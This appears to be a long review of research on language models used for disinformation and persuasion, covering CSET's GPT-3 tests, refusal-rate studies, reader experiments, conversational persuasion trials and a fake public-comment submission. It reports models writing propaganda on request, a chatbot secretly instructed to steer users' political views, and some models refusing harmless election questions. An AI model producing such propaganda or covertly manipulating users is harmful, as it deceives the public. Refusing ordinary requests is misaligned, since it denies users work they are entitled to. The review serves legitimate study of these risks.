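The change removed most of the technical work. A handful of typical examples was now enough, and a member of an extremist forum has plenty of those. Users still needed to know how the group talks, which extremists do and most programmers don't.

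Extremists could not necessarily use GPT-3, because OpenAI still had to approve each applicant. McGuffie and Newhouse called the company's preventive measures strong and worried mainly about an unregulated copy. Between 2019 and 2020, the skill needed for this kind of misuse fell sharply, but permission to use the best model became harder to get.

McGuffie and Newhouse took every example in their paper from the first or second attempt at a prompt, to avoid showing only lucky results. This suggests that an operator would not have to discard many outputs. However, McGuffie and Newhouse did not count how many outputs were usable, and they wrote the prompts themselves, as specialists in extremism.

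The Middlebury team's 2020 paper supports its description of the generated text better than its judgement of the danger. The team compared the outputs with four features that research associates with online radicalisation, such as a strong group identity and the impression of a large movement, but gave no scores. They also acknowledged that researchers still did not know exactly to what extent online material contributes to violence. In 2019 the team had planned a survey to test whether experts and lay people could tell real extremist texts from fake ones. The 2020 paper again recommended a survey of readers as future work.

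### CSET's six tasks

CSET researchers Ben Buchanan, Andrew Lohn, Micah Musser and Katerina Sedova ran the broadest test before ChatGPT and published the results in *Truth, Lies, and Automation* in May 2021. OpenAI gave them free access to GPT-3. The researchers divided the writing in a disinformation campaign into six tasks and tried the model on each.

| Task | What GPT-3 had to write | CSET's verdict |
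|---|---|---|
| Reiteration | Many short, varied messages on one theme, such as climate change denial | Excellent, with little human involvement |
| Elaboration | A medium-length story developed from a headline | Good, and consistent after fine-tuning |
| Manipulation | A news article rewritten to suit a chosen point of view | Reasonably good, in a small study |
| Seeding | New stories that could form the basis of a conspiracy theory | Easily imitated QAnon's style; effect on followers unknown |
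| Wedging | Messages aimed at members of a group, for instance a religious one, to prompt action or deepen divisions | Credible within minutes when a person helped; used stereotypes and racist language |
| Persuasion | Messages meant to change readers' opinions | Changed some answers in a survey when people selected the messages |

Reiteration suited GPT-3 because the texts were short, and errors become more likely as a text gets longer. Breaking Defense's *Researchers Warn Of ‘Dangerous’ Artificial Intelligence-Generated Disinformation At Scale* (2021) describes a demonstration in which the team gave GPT-3 five recent tweets from CSET's account, and it wrote any number of others in the same tone. Infosecurity Magazine (2021) reports another demonstration, in which the researchers gave GPT-3 a few hashtags and five tweets about election conspiracies. GPT-3 mentioned a former aide to Hillary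 Clinton who was a familiar villain in such posts, although none of the five tweets had mentioned her.

To test elaboration, the team had GPT-3 write stories from headlines in the *New York Times*, the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times* and the *Epoch Times*. They then used a program built by CSET to check whether each story resembled the outlet its headline came from. The program matched the *New York Times* stories to the right outlet only 52% of the time. GPT-3 did better with extreme headlines than with neutral ones.

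The team got much better results by fine-tuning GPT-2, which according to Lohn took a fairly small set of articles and half an hour of training. An older model that anyone could download therefore imitated a particular newspaper better than GPT-3 did, if the user knew how to train it. Technical skill was less necessary by 2021, but it could still improve the output.

Manipulation was too difficult for GPT-3 in one step, so CSET's researchers split it up. GPT-3 first reduced an article to a short list of its main points. The researchers gave these points a new slant, and GPT-3 wrote a new article from them. They tried this on five Associated Press stories about events too recent for the model to know, asking for versions strongly for or against the subject. Readers rated the results less authentic than the originals, Infosecurity Magazine reports. Five stories are too few to support much more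 than CSET's own cautious verdict.

Vice reports that the team decided, for ethical reasons, not to show the conspiracy stories to the public, so no one outside the project read them. QAnon is also easy for a model to imitate because its messages are vague and often hardly make sense, so GPT-3's lapses looked like part of the style. The same model might have failed to imitate a conspiracy theory that depends on detailed argument.

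### Working as a team with the model

The CSET researchers concluded that GPT-3 could help people in a disinformation operation produce far more passable or good messages, but would not replace everyone involved. They found that it worked best when a capable person kept adjusting the prompts based on the results.

In an article about a protest in Washington in June 2020, GPT-3 called Donald Trump, then the president, "Mayor Trump". The researchers removed such mistakes and showed the article to colleagues, most of whom found it hard to tell whether a person or a machine had written it. As Breaking Defense presents it, this was an informal check without figures, but it explains why the team thought errors like this, which a native speaker can correct in seconds, were a small obstacle.

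The team did not think a program could do everything the Internet Research Agency had done. Axios' *The disinformation threat from text-generating AI* (2021) quotes the team's suggestion that a few senior managers might one day instruct a machine and choose from its output instead of supervising teams of writers. Buchanan thought the main advantage would be the chance to try many versions of a message and see which caught on. Lohn pointed out that operators would still need many social media accounts, and that running GPT-3 on a large scale cost too much for individual hackers, though not for powerful states.

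The Next Web (2021) objected that GPT-3 was useful only for tweet-length snippets, that people had to sift heavily through even these, and that a person could make up plausible nonsense faster and more cheaply. The report does not settle this, because the team never gave the same six tasks to a propagandist working without a model. The tests therefore do not show how much time the model saved or whether its messages were any better.

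Musser later found in a cost analysis that an operator can afford to discard most of what a model writes, which answers part of the objection. The analysis also shows why a single success rate would be hard to interpret. A reviewer who spends longer on prompts and corrections will get a larger share of usable texts but will get through fewer texts in an hour. A test would have to record both the share and the time to show whether the team saves money.

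### The survey on Afghanistan and China

For the persuasion task, the researchers tested GPT-3's writing on members of the public. They had it write short arguments for and against two policies, withdrawing the remaining American troops from Afghanistan and imposing sanctions on China, and chose which arguments to use. Dunhill (2021), in *AI Writes False News Remarkably Well With Little Human Input*, reports a sample of 1,171 Americans, while Infosecurity Magazine mentions about 1,700 participants.

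The best-known result concerns sanctions on China. Among respondents who read five messages against sanctions, 40% opposed sanctions, compared with 22% of a control group. CSET describes this as a doubling. Messages in favour of sanctions had much less effect, and the researchers could not explain the difference. CSET reports that messages about Afghanistan also changed some respondents' positions.

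Respondents found the messages at least somewhat convincing 63% of the time, according to Dunhill, and 70% of the time if the message agreed with what they already thought. Musser took this to mean that the arguments might not have to be particularly good, since a propagandist may have an effect by showing people a large number of mediocre ones.

An 18-point difference is large for five short messages. However, the respondents answered soon after reading them, on a foreign policy question to which many had perhaps given little thought, and Musser told Breaking Defense that nobody knew how long the effect would last. Survey respondents also read the messages they are given, which people may not do on social media. The main limitation is that the experiment did not include messages written by people. It shows that GPT-3 could write one-sided arguments that shift answers in a survey, but a person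 might have written equally effective ones with little effort. The later experiment *How Persuasive Is AI-generated Propaganda?* did compare GPT-3's articles with texts written by people.

CSET called its results a low-end estimate because governments with more money and fewer scruples could do more with the same technology. The estimate is plausibly low for the quality of the text, but less clearly so for its effect on readers, since a real campaign would have to reach them first.

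### From ability to refusal

By early 2023, showing that a model could write a misleading article was no longer very interesting. ChatGPT's users could see for themselves how well it wrote, and OpenAI had trained it to refuse inappropriate requests. Researchers therefore began to send models a fixed list of harmful requests and count the refusals.

GPT-3 already fulfilled fewer requests for false tweets than for accurate ones. In a study by Spitale and others, it fulfilled 99 of 101 requests for accurate tweets and 80 of 102 requests for false ones, on subjects such as vaccines and climate change. Williams, Burke-Moore and colleagues (2025) cite the study in *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*.

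NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, ran the best-known early test of the new chatbots. In 2023 its analysts Jack Brewster and McKenzie Sadeghi prompted ChatGPT and Google's Bard with a sample of 100 false stories. ChatGPT produced content for 98 of them and Bard for 80. OpenAI's safety training did little to stop such requests. But the analysts chose stories they already knew to be false, and the test did not measure whether the articles would have convinced anyone or whether a propagandist would have struggled to write them by hand.

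Unlike the earlier tests, a refusal rate also depends on how often a model declines requests, rather than on what it can write. McGuffie and Newhouse had shown what GPT-3 could write, and later models were unlikely to lose that ability. But a developer can change how often a model refuses from one version to the next, so a figure for ChatGPT in 2023 applies only to the versions tested then.

### Thirteen models and an invented British campaign

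Williams and colleagues, most of them at the Alan Turing Institute in London, tested 13 models in the same way, from GPT-2 in 2019 to Meta's Llama 3 in April 2024. They wrote 2,200 requests for an imaginary disinformation campaign in Britain. Half concerned false information about voting in particular towns, such as a changed election date. The other half mostly concerned invented stories about 50 members of Parliament. The requests covered four stages: a news article, a profile for a fake social media account, a post reacting to the news, and a reply agreeing with the post.

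The researchers used plain requests throughout. They had one of the 13 models, GPT-3.5 Turbo, sort all the answers into four categories: compliance, outright refusal, "soft" refusal (an answer that avoids giving what was asked for) and incoherent text. They checked 100 answers by hand and found that GPT-3.5 Turbo had identified nearly all the refusals, but that about one in six of the answers it labelled as refusals were not refusals. The true refusal rates may therefore be slightly lower than the published ones.

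The models refused only 12.4% of the requests about politicians and 6.8% of those about voting. Only Llama 2 and two Google models, Gemma and Gemini 1.0 Pro, refused more than a tenth of the requests in either set. The five oldest models accounted for 83.5% of the soft refusals and incoherent answers, probably because they could not do the task. Counting all unsuccessful requests together would have made GPT-2 look cautious, though it failed mostly because it lacked the ability.

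Newer models were not consistently stricter, as Llama 3 refused much less often than Llama 2. The researchers also asked the models 50 harmless questions about elections. Llama 2 and Gemma refused some of these, so their refusals were partly a response to the topic of elections itself.

The three models that refused most often were also inconsistent in what they refused. They were more likely to refuse to write from a right-wing point of view than from a left-wing one. They refused more often when the target was a woman or a Labour politician, and most often when the target was both. These differences have little to do with how harmful the text would be, which suggests that the models had learned to react to certain names and labels.

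Whether a model should refuse these requests is also debatable. One in eleven asked only for a short profile of a left-wing or right-wing resident of some town, which a novelist might want too. Another group concerned a politician approving a nuclear power station. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that much of the material looks harmless by itself, and they do not claim that models should refuse all of it. The deception comes from combining a false story, a fake person and a staged reaction, which a model cannot detect when it receives one request at a time. A low refusal rate on this test is therefore weaker evidence of carelessness than it would be if every request were plainly malicious.

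### Could readers tell?

The same study tested the quality of the texts on 2,340 people in Britain. Each participant saw texts from one model mixed with an equal number by human authors, and had to tell them apart. For nine of the 13 models, participants judged the model's texts to be human more than half the time on average. The rate was 62% for Llama 3 and 59% for Gemini 1.0 Pro, and on average participants judged these two models' texts to be human more often than the human-written ones. GPT-2 and Google's T5, both from 2019, did worst.

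Model size mattered less than might be expected. Some small open-weight models, which run on an ordinary personal computer, did about as well as GPT-4. Taken together, the models did worst on the local voting stories, where the participants, all Londoners, judged 44% of the texts to be human-written. Local detail has often exposed foreign operations, and the models of early 2024 apparently still had some trouble with it.

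Another team of researchers wrote the human texts to order, so the models were compared with academics imitating propagandists. The participants knew that some texts came from a machine and were looking for signs of it, which readers of social media seldom do. This probably made the test harder for the models than real life would be. But propaganda has to do more than pass for human, and the test did not require participants to believe what they read.

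Williams and colleagues also compared costs. A Chinese content service charges about $15 for an article, or $4,500 a month for ten articles a day. Gemini could write the same number for 30 cents, and Llama 3 on a rented machine for $9. These figures leave out the person who reads and corrects the articles, whose wages make up most of the cost in Musser's model, so the real saving would be much smaller.

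The individual refusal rates are a poor guide to the models of late 2026, because the newest of the 13 models is more than two and a half years old and none is an Anthropic Claude model. The difficulty with harmless-looking requests is more likely to have lasted, because it comes from judging each request separately. Williams and colleagues doubted that training models to refuse could ever fully prevent this kind of misuse, and thought providers were more likely to catch it by looking for patterns in a user's requests over time.

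## Experiments on whether readers are deceived or persuaded

Experiments on readers have measured whether they recognise machine-written text, whether they find it credible, and whether it changes their minds. The British test by Williams and colleagues measured only recognition. Researchers have sometimes drawn conclusions about one outcome from data on another, so the questions in each survey matter.

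### Recognising machine-written text

When Brown and colleagues introduced GPT-3 in 2020, they asked participants to read news articles of about 500 words and judge whether a person or a model had written each one. Participants were right 52% of the time with GPT-3, barely better than chance. They were right 88% of the time about articles from a deliberately bad model, a small version of GPT-3 with extra randomness. They were evidently paying attention, but found too little in GPT-3's articles to tell that a model had written them.

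Some articles were much more deceptive than others. Only 12% of judgements were correct for a report that the United Methodist Church had agreed to split over gay marriage. According to this article, a group left in 1968 to form the Evangelical United Brethren Church. The Brethren actually merged with the Methodists that year, but few readers know enough church history to notice the error. Participants did best on a piece about the actor Joaquin Phoenix's tuxedo, in which a television presenter says "You can change your mind" three times in a row, but even then only 61% of judgements were correct.

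Training helps a little. *Language Model Behavior* (2023), a survey of research on these models, reports that people in one experiment reached only about 55% accuracy even after instructions and examples. But Solaiman and colleagues describe a study in which university students who first went through several examples as a group did much better than untrained online workers, who performed at about chance.

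Short texts are harder still, because they contain fewer clues. Spitale, Biller-Andorno and Germani (2023), in *AI model GPT-3 (dis)informs us better than humans*, tested tweets on eleven subjects, including vaccines, climate change and the flat Earth. They had GPT-3 write accurate and false tweets and collected real ones of both kinds from Twitter. The 697 respondents, most of them from English-speaking countries, judged whether each tweet came from a person or a machine. They attributed 63% of the real tweets and 63% of GPT-3's to people, so they were practically unable to tell the two apart. They seem to have sensed this, since their average confidence in spotting machine text fell from 2.7 to 1.7 on a five-point scale before they learned their scores.

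### Judging whether a text is true

Spitale's respondents also judged whether each tweet was accurate. They recognised 92% of the false tweets by people and 89% of those by GPT-3. The difference is statistically significant, but Spitale and colleagues call it small, and it is the basis for the word "disinforms" in their title. GPT-3 had a much larger advantage with accurate tweets, since respondents judged 84% of its accurate tweets to be accurate but only 72% of those by real users.

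These figures cover only tweets in which GPT-3 had done what the researchers asked. Respondents also knew that some tweets were false and had to look for them, on subjects where many people already know the answer. Readers would probably miss more falsehoods about a subject they didn't learn about at school, such as an obscure foreign conflict.

News articles can appear authoritative in a way that tweets cannot. *All the News That's Fit to Fabricate* (Kreps, McCain and Brundage, 2020) reports three experiments with GPT-2 on the credibility of such articles. OpenAI, where Brundage worked, gave the team early access to the model under a non-disclosure agreement.

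For the first experiment, in the summer of 2019, they took the opening of a *New York Times* report about the American seizure of a North Korean cargo ship and had each of the three largest versions of GPT-2 write the rest. They picked the best three or four of about 20 outputs from each version. About 500 people per version, recruited through Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, read a story and rated its credibility.

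Majalla's *Not Your Father's Bots*, a reprint of an article by Kreps and McCain in *Foreign Affairs*, gives the results for the smallest of the three versions of GPT-2. Depending on the story, 58% to 72% of readers found the model's text credible, compared with 83% for the original article. About a quarter of those who read the original would have shared it on social media, and a similar proportion would have shared the least credible of GPT-2's stories. Solaiman and colleagues report credibility of around 75% for the two larger versions, statistically similar to that of the genuine article.

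These stories were the best of the batch, but they were still odd. The *Appendix* (2020) to the paper gives examples of errors that the team tried to filter out, including the statement that DPRK, the abbreviation of North Korea's official name, is "the initials of North Korean leader Kim Jong Un's father". One of the stories that participants read contains that statement anyway, and another quotes Kim on "comprehensive sports management restoration". Most readers of each story still called it credible. Each story opened with genuine *Times* text, and some readers had presumably stopped reading closely by the time they reached the nonsense.

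In the third experiment, in October 2019, the researchers stopped picking stories by hand. OpenAI generated 300 stories with each version, and a short program removed advertisements, newsletter offers and unfinished last sentences. About 200 people per version each read a different story and rated how believable, accurate and clear it was. Average combined scores, on a scale from 1 to 10, were 6.07 for the smallest version, 6.72 for the middle one and 6.91 for the largest. The difference between the two larger versions was not statistically significant. According to Solaiman and colleagues, the largest version's advantage came mainly from its best stories. An operator who selects the best output would therefore gain more from a larger model than one who publishes everything. Nobody in this experiment rated a genuine article, so the scores cannot be used to judge whether an unselected GPT-2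 story can match one.

Participants could also explain their ratings. Many could not follow the logic of the story, and one objected that it mentioned two long nuclear wars between the United States and North Korea. Some suspected "fake news", but none suggested that a machine had written the story. Others noticed mistakes or missing sources and still found the story plausible. One reader wrote that it "fits with how N. Korea behave", and another that it sounded like something Donald Trump would let happen. These readers were comparing the story with what they already believed, which is sensible but does little to help people detect false stories that agree with their opinions.

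According to the paper's abstract, people are largely unable to tell AI-written text from human text. But participants in the first two experiments were asked how credible the story was, and never who had written it. The credibility finding is solid enough, but the tests by Brown and Spitale are better evidence on whether people can recognize AI-written text.

### Party loyalty and warnings

The second experiment tested how politics affects credibility. In September 2019, 1,506 people read about a caravan of Central American migrants heading for the US border. Some read original reports from the left-leaning *Huffington Post*, the Associated Press or the right-leaning Fox News, and others read GPT-2's continuations of the openings of those reports. A third group read the continuations with a warning that the article might contain false or AI-generated content.

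The researchers did not label the outlets, but readers apparently recognised the political slant. Kreps and colleagues report in their summary of the research that Democrats found the original *Huffington Post* story most credible and Republicans the original Fox story. The warning made both groups doubt the GPT-2 version of the *Huffington Post* story. It did not change Democrats' view of the Fox version, because they had hardly believed it before.

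None of the stories changed what people thought about the level of immigration. The *Appendix* reports the same for the border wall, which Republicans supported and Democrats opposed whatever they had read.

### Real propaganda against GPT-3

The main experiment on persuasion by machine-written articles produced a very different result. Josh Goldstein and four colleagues surveyed 8,221 Americans in December 2021, almost a year before ChatGPT, and published the study in February 2024 as *How Persuasive Is AI-generated Propaganda?*. They generated the articles with the original GPT-3, not InstructGPT.

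They began with six articles that journalists or researchers had traced to covert campaigns from Russia or Iran, and summed up the main claim of each in a sentence. One claim was that most US drone strikes in the Middle East had targeted civilians. Another was that Saudi Arabia had promised to help pay for the wall on the Mexican border. Some of the claims are false and others are debatable.

The researchers produced the GPT-3 versions by giving the model one or two sentences from the original article that stated its main point, along with three propaganda articles on other subjects as examples of style. They kept three outputs per topic and discarded others only for being too long or too short. Each respondent read articles on two of the six topics and said whether they agreed with the main claim on each. Respondents also rated the claims on the other four topics without reading about them,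 which provided the baseline.

| What respondents had read on the topic | Share who agreed with the claim |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 24.4% |
| The original propaganda | 47.4% |
| GPT-3's articles, all outputs | 43.5% |
| GPT-3's articles, without two that missed the point | 45.6% |
| GPT-3's articles from an edited prompt | 46.4% |
| The best of three GPT-3 articles from an edited prompt | 52.7% |

With almost no human work, GPT-3 produced articles that had about five-sixths of the original propaganda's persuasive effect. Most were roughly as persuasive as the original on the same topic, but a few poor ones lowered the average. In the first test of a human-machine team, a person read all 18 articles and removed the two that did not make the intended claim. In the second, the researchers rewrote the prompt in better English because the original propaganda contained typing and grammar mistakes.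 After either step, the remaining difference from the original was not statistically significant.

The 52.7% figure needs more caution because the researchers calculated it using only the article on each topic that had persuaded the most respondents. Some of those articles probably came first partly by luck. A propagandist could copy the method only by testing articles on an audience beforehand, although the researchers point out that crowd workers could do this. There is good evidence that GPT-3 could match these propagandists, but weaker evidence that it could beat them.

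The original propaganda articles also set a fairly low standard, since only 38.7% of respondents found them trustworthy and barely half thought they were well written. GPT-3's articles did at least as well on both measures. More people agreed with the propaganda's claims than trusted the articles, so readers can evidently accept a claim from a source they doubt. Kreps and colleagues had instead found that most readers believed the story but did not change their opinions.

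### Why the two results differ

GPT-3 produced better text, but that cannot be the main explanation. The genuine reports from Fox News and the *Huffington Post* did not change anyone's views on immigration either, so better imitations were unlikely to.

A better explanation for the different results is that the surveys measured different things. Goldstein's team asked whether respondents agreed with a claim that the article had just made. Someone who has never thought about Saudi Arabia and the border wall, and then reads that the Saudis have promised money for it, has new information and may well repeat it. Kreps's team asked whether the United States should admit more or fewer immigrants, which is a question about values as well as facts, and the stories did not directly argue for an answer. GPT-2 just continued a news report, and as Kreps and McCain wrote in the article reprinted by Majalla,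 nobody could easily make it argue for a particular point of view.

The two teams also compared different groups. Goldstein's team used people who had read nothing on the topic as a baseline. In Kreps's immigration experiment, everyone read a story about the caravan and gave their views on immigration only afterwards. This design can show that one story moved readers more than another, but it would miss any effect that all the stories shared.

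The topics probably affected the results too. By 2019 Americans had been arguing about Trump's wall for four years, and their party told them what to think of it, but few had a settled opinion on whether the United States had attacked Syria to gain control of an oil-rich region. CSET's survey on sanctions against China, another subject that many Americans seldom think about, also found a large effect.

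Both teams asked their questions in the same survey in which people read the articles, so timing does not explain the difference. But Goldstein's team did not question respondents again a week later, so its result does not show whether any change in opinion lasted. The researchers could not ethically have left people misinformed to test this, and at the end of the survey they told everyone that the articles came from propaganda sources and might contain false information.

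Kreps and McCain did not regard their result as proof that such text is harmless. In Brookings' *Taking GPT-2 head-to-head with the New York Times*, they pointed out that the Internet Research Agency had tried to entrench Americans' opinions, not change them. A propagandist might also produce so much noise that people stop listening to the news. A survey that measures changes of opinion after a single article would detect neither effect.

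### Persuasion in conversation

After ChatGPT, researchers turned to models that could hold a conversation. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), published in *Science*, is the largest study. Many of the researchers worked at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. Between December 2024 and May 2025, 76,977 British adults discussed a political issue, drawn from a set of 707, with one of 19 models instructed to persuade them. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the chat, and the team compared the results with those of a control group that had no persuasive chat.

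The average effect was 9.4 points. This is not directly comparable to the 19-point increase for GPT-3's propaganda, because Hackenburg's figure is how far the average person moved along the scale, while Goldstein's is the increase in the share of people who agreed. Hackenburg's team did compare the two formats on the same scale, by having some participants read a 200-word message by the same model instead of chatting with it. Conversation was 41% more persuasive than the message with GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI, and 52% more persuasive with its successor GPT-4.5.

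When the researchers contacted participants a month after they had talked to GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the original change remained. This lasting change suggests that people had not merely given the answer they thought the researchers wanted. The experiments with articles had no such follow-up.

The team also tested eight persuasion strategies. Telling the model to provide facts and evidence worked best, moving people 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Telling stories or appealing to the listener's moral values worked less well. Across the strategies, each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

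### Accuracy and personalisation

The models made 466,769 checkable claims. The researchers used another model with web search to rate them, after confirming on a sample that its ratings largely agreed with those of professional fact-checkers. It rated 81% of the claims as accurate. The share fell when models argued hardest. For a March 2025 version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate when it was told to use facts and evidence, compared with 78% under other instructions.

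The data do not show that false claims persuade people better. When the team told one model to invent its information, the model made slightly more false claims than under the ordinary instruction to use facts, but it was no more persuasive. In general, a conversation with more false claims was no more persuasive than one with the same number of claims and fewer falsehoods. Models pushed to produce a lot of evidence apparently run out of good evidence and keep making claims. The errors are a side effect of the attempt to persuade, but the reader still receives them and has little time to check 25 claims in a live chat.

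Early forecasters had worried about propaganda tailored to each reader, so Hackenburg and colleagues tested three ways of personalising a model's arguments. In the simplest, the model received the participant's initial opinion and the reasons for it. The other two involved training on this kind of information along with details such as age, gender and party. On average, personalisation added only 0.43 points, and no method added more than one. This counts against the idea that a model needs detailed information about its target. However, a model in conversation already tailors its replies to what the person says, and the experiment measured only the effect of giving it extra information.

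Training was more useful to a propagandist than personal data. The researchers trained a second model to predict which of several possible replies would change a person's mind most, and used it to choose each reply. This raised the effect of a small open-weight model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, from about 6 points to 9, matching the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. But training the second model took more than 56,000 earlier conversations, and a propagandist would have to collect a similar set.

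When the team combined the most persuasive choices of model, instruction, training and personalisation, the estimated effect was 15.9 points overall and 26.5 points among people who initially disagreed. Nearly 30% of the claims in these conversations were inaccurate.

### Against skilled human persuaders

A propagandist who can already hire people needs to know whether a model would be more persuasive. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had models compete against several groups of human persuaders, with both sides arguing in writing about British policy issues. They offered the best humans prizes of up to £1,000.

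| Human persuaders | Points by which they moved people | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| The best tenth from a tournament of 1,154 workers | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters had helped to choose the issues and had prepared for about eight hours. Forty-three of them came back for the coaching, in which they practised against the AI and saw what it would have written in their place. They used more facts afterwards, but their improvement was not statistically significant. None of the 275 people who argued against the models in these first two studies had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average.

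The AI's advantage came from speed and length. A debater took about 95 seconds to write 54 words, while the AI produced 294 words almost at once. When the researchers made the AI reply at human speed and in messages of human length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. This matters for influence operations on social media, because a fake person who answers every comment within a second with 300 words of statistics looks like a machine. An operator who makes the replies look human would lose the advantage but still save on wages.

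Stating an opinion in a survey takes no commitment, so the team also measured donations. In its last study, the AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm at getting people to donate to Save the Children. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) also measured behaviour, including whether people gave away a bonus payment, and found sizeable effects. Conversation with an AI can therefore affect what people do as well as the opinions they report, although participants in these experiments talked to the AI because a researcher had arranged it.

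### What paid respondents cannot show

All these experiments paid people to read or chat, whereas a propagandist has to find an audience. In the 2025 study, participants could stop after two exchanges and still receive their fee, but they stayed for seven on average, which suggests that they found the discussion interesting once it had begun. The study does not show that they would have started it without being paid, and Hackenburg and colleagues call this perhaps the most important limit on how far their results apply outside a survey.

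In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) measured how large the difference can be. They built a chatbot with web search and other features of commercial chatbots, and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota to use it for everyday tasks. After four weeks, they randomly assigned 3,160 people to groups. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against the user's position on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. Two other groups used an ordinary chatbot over the same period. People in one of these two groups then each had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their position, as in the usual kind of experiment.

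The eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's answers vary. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. The researchers calculated that in a vote on a monthly payment of $1,500, the open conversation would have shifted 21% of votes and the hidden persuasion about 1%, which is too small to distinguish from no change.

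One obstacle was that the chatbot had few opportunities to bring up basic income. The team had picked the topic because it touches on jobs, money and AI, yet after five weeks the chatbot had mentioned it to only a third of the people in the group. The researchers then added economic news and suggested topics to the home page, and the share rose to 60%. Few people bring up politics with a chatbot unprompted. Velez and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, showing that only about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting in the last week of September 2026, shortly before the US midterm elections.

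Even people who did receive the hidden arguments moved by an estimated 0.068 standard deviations, less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation, so lack of opportunity only partly explains the weaker effect. A typical hidden attempt contained 54 words about basic income, compared with 212 in the open chat. A passing remark in an answer about household budgets is a weak argument, but a longer one would have revealed the chatbot's aim. Even with such short passages, users in the group were slightly more likely to find the chatbot biased and slightly less willing to keep using it.

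The study was limited to one subject, and participants were paid to have at least ten conversations a week, so real users might have given the chatbot even fewer openings. A company willing to retrain its model, rather than just instruct it, might do better. The experiment also imitates the owner of a popular chatbot, and most propagandists are not in that position. Someone who runs fake accounts on a social network can raise a political subject openly at any time and hide only who is speaking, but has to persuade unpaid strangers to reply.

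## Trials on real institutions and unsuspecting people

Velez and colleagues' chatbot secretly argued with people, but they had agreed to use a research chatbot. Some researchers have gone further and sent machine-written text to people who did not know they were in a study, or who thought the study was about something else. Such trials can show whether a government website accepts a thousand generated letters, or whether an employee clicks on a link during a busy day. They also deceive people, so it matters whether the researchers could have learned the same thing another way.

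### The net neutrality comments

American federal agencies usually have to invite public comments before they adopt a rule, and must consider the relevant ones. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission received about 22 million comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality, the principle that internet providers may not block or favour particular websites. Weiss's *Deepfake Bot Submissions to Federal Public Comment Websites* reports that more than 21 million of them showed signs of being generated by simple search-and-replace programs.

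Such a program fills the slots of a fixed sentence with interchangeable phrases. One campaign's sentence had eight slots. With three phrases for each slot, a program can make 3⁸, or 6,561, versions. Investigators can see the pattern if they compare enough of them. Some of the false names were also obvious, and at least ten comments were submitted under the name Elvis Presley.

Accounts differ on who sent the comments. Weiss attributes most of the duplicates to campaigns for repeal, and cites estimates that more than 99% of the unique comments opposed repeal. In Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement*, the political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner mention over eight million comments from a campaign against net neutrality, but also seven million from a single college student who supported it. All three writers agree that repetition exposed the fakes, and a language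 model would remove that clue.

### A thousand comments about Medicaid

Max Weiss, who was studying government at Harvard, spent the summer of 2019 campaigning for Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for Americans with low incomes. He saw how much work advocacy groups put into collecting good public comments, and realised that a computer program could submit fake ones, according to the Harvard Gazette's *How I hacked the government (it was easier than you may think)*. That autumn, the agency in charge of Medicaid was taking comments on Idaho's request to impose work requirements on recipients.

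Weiss fine-tuned GPT-2 on 18,896 comments about similar plans in 17 other states, after changing the place names to fit Idaho. The model produced 179,034 comments. He read 2,082 of them and kept 1,001 (48%) that were coherent and relevant. He did not time the sorting but described it as quick. Musser later estimated that a language model saves money on average once about a quarter of its output is usable, so Weiss's model probably would have saved money, at least for texts this short and repetitive.

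Between 26 and 30 October 2019, his program submitted 1,001 comments to the agency's website. The site stopped accepting connections from his laptop's IP address after 897 comments, but accepted the other 104 from different addresses. His comments made up 55.3% of the 1,810 the agency had when the comment period closed. His comments covered costs, paperwork and lost coverage, and some included invented testimony, such as that of a social worker with over 35 years' experience.

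Weiss then recruited people online to judge whether comments came from a person or a program. They first had to sort six easy examples, half of them obviously machine-written, with no more than one mistake. The 108 who passed were right 49.63% of the time, no better than chance. They recognised only 31% of the program's comments. They also mistook a third of the human ones for machine text, apparently because of typing errors, capital letters and leftovers from a form letter.

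None of these raters worked for the agency. Weiss withdrew his comments on the first working day after the deadline, so the trial could not show whether officials who regularly read such comments would have noticed the fakes, or whether the fakes would have affected the decision. Because an agency has to respond to arguments rather than count votes, a thousand rewordings of familiar objections might have increased its workload more than they strengthened the case against Idaho's plan.

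### What the smallest GPT-2 could do

Weiss used the version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, which OpenAI had published in February 2019 while withholding the larger versions on the idea that risk rises with size. OpenAI released the full model on 5 November, the day after Weiss told the agency what he had done. Withholding the full model could not have prevented this kind of misuse, because the smallest version was good enough to write public comments after training on suitable examples.

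The delay may still have served a purpose. Weiss kept his comments short to avoid mistakes, and he still threw away half. Kreps and colleagues did not test the version he used, but they had found that readers rated news stories by the two largest versions more highly than those by the version with 355 million parameters, so a bigger model might well matter for articles. A developer deciding what to withhold has to consider how good the text must be for each use, and comments of a few sentences did not have to be very good.

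The website was also easy to attack. It had a text box and a button but no CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to block programs. Weiss said the submissions cost under $100 and described himself as a novice coder. He recommended adding CAPTCHAs, though he expected determined attackers to find ways around them.

### Did Weiss need to submit the comments?

Weiss did not ask the agency for permission, and his paper describes no ethics review. But he limited the number of comments to avoid overwhelming the site, marked each one with a tag, and sent the agency a list of them all with his request to withdraw them. He made the program that submitted them available only to researchers who asked for it. Still, for a few days the public record of a decision about poor people's health insurance contained hundreds of comments from invented people.

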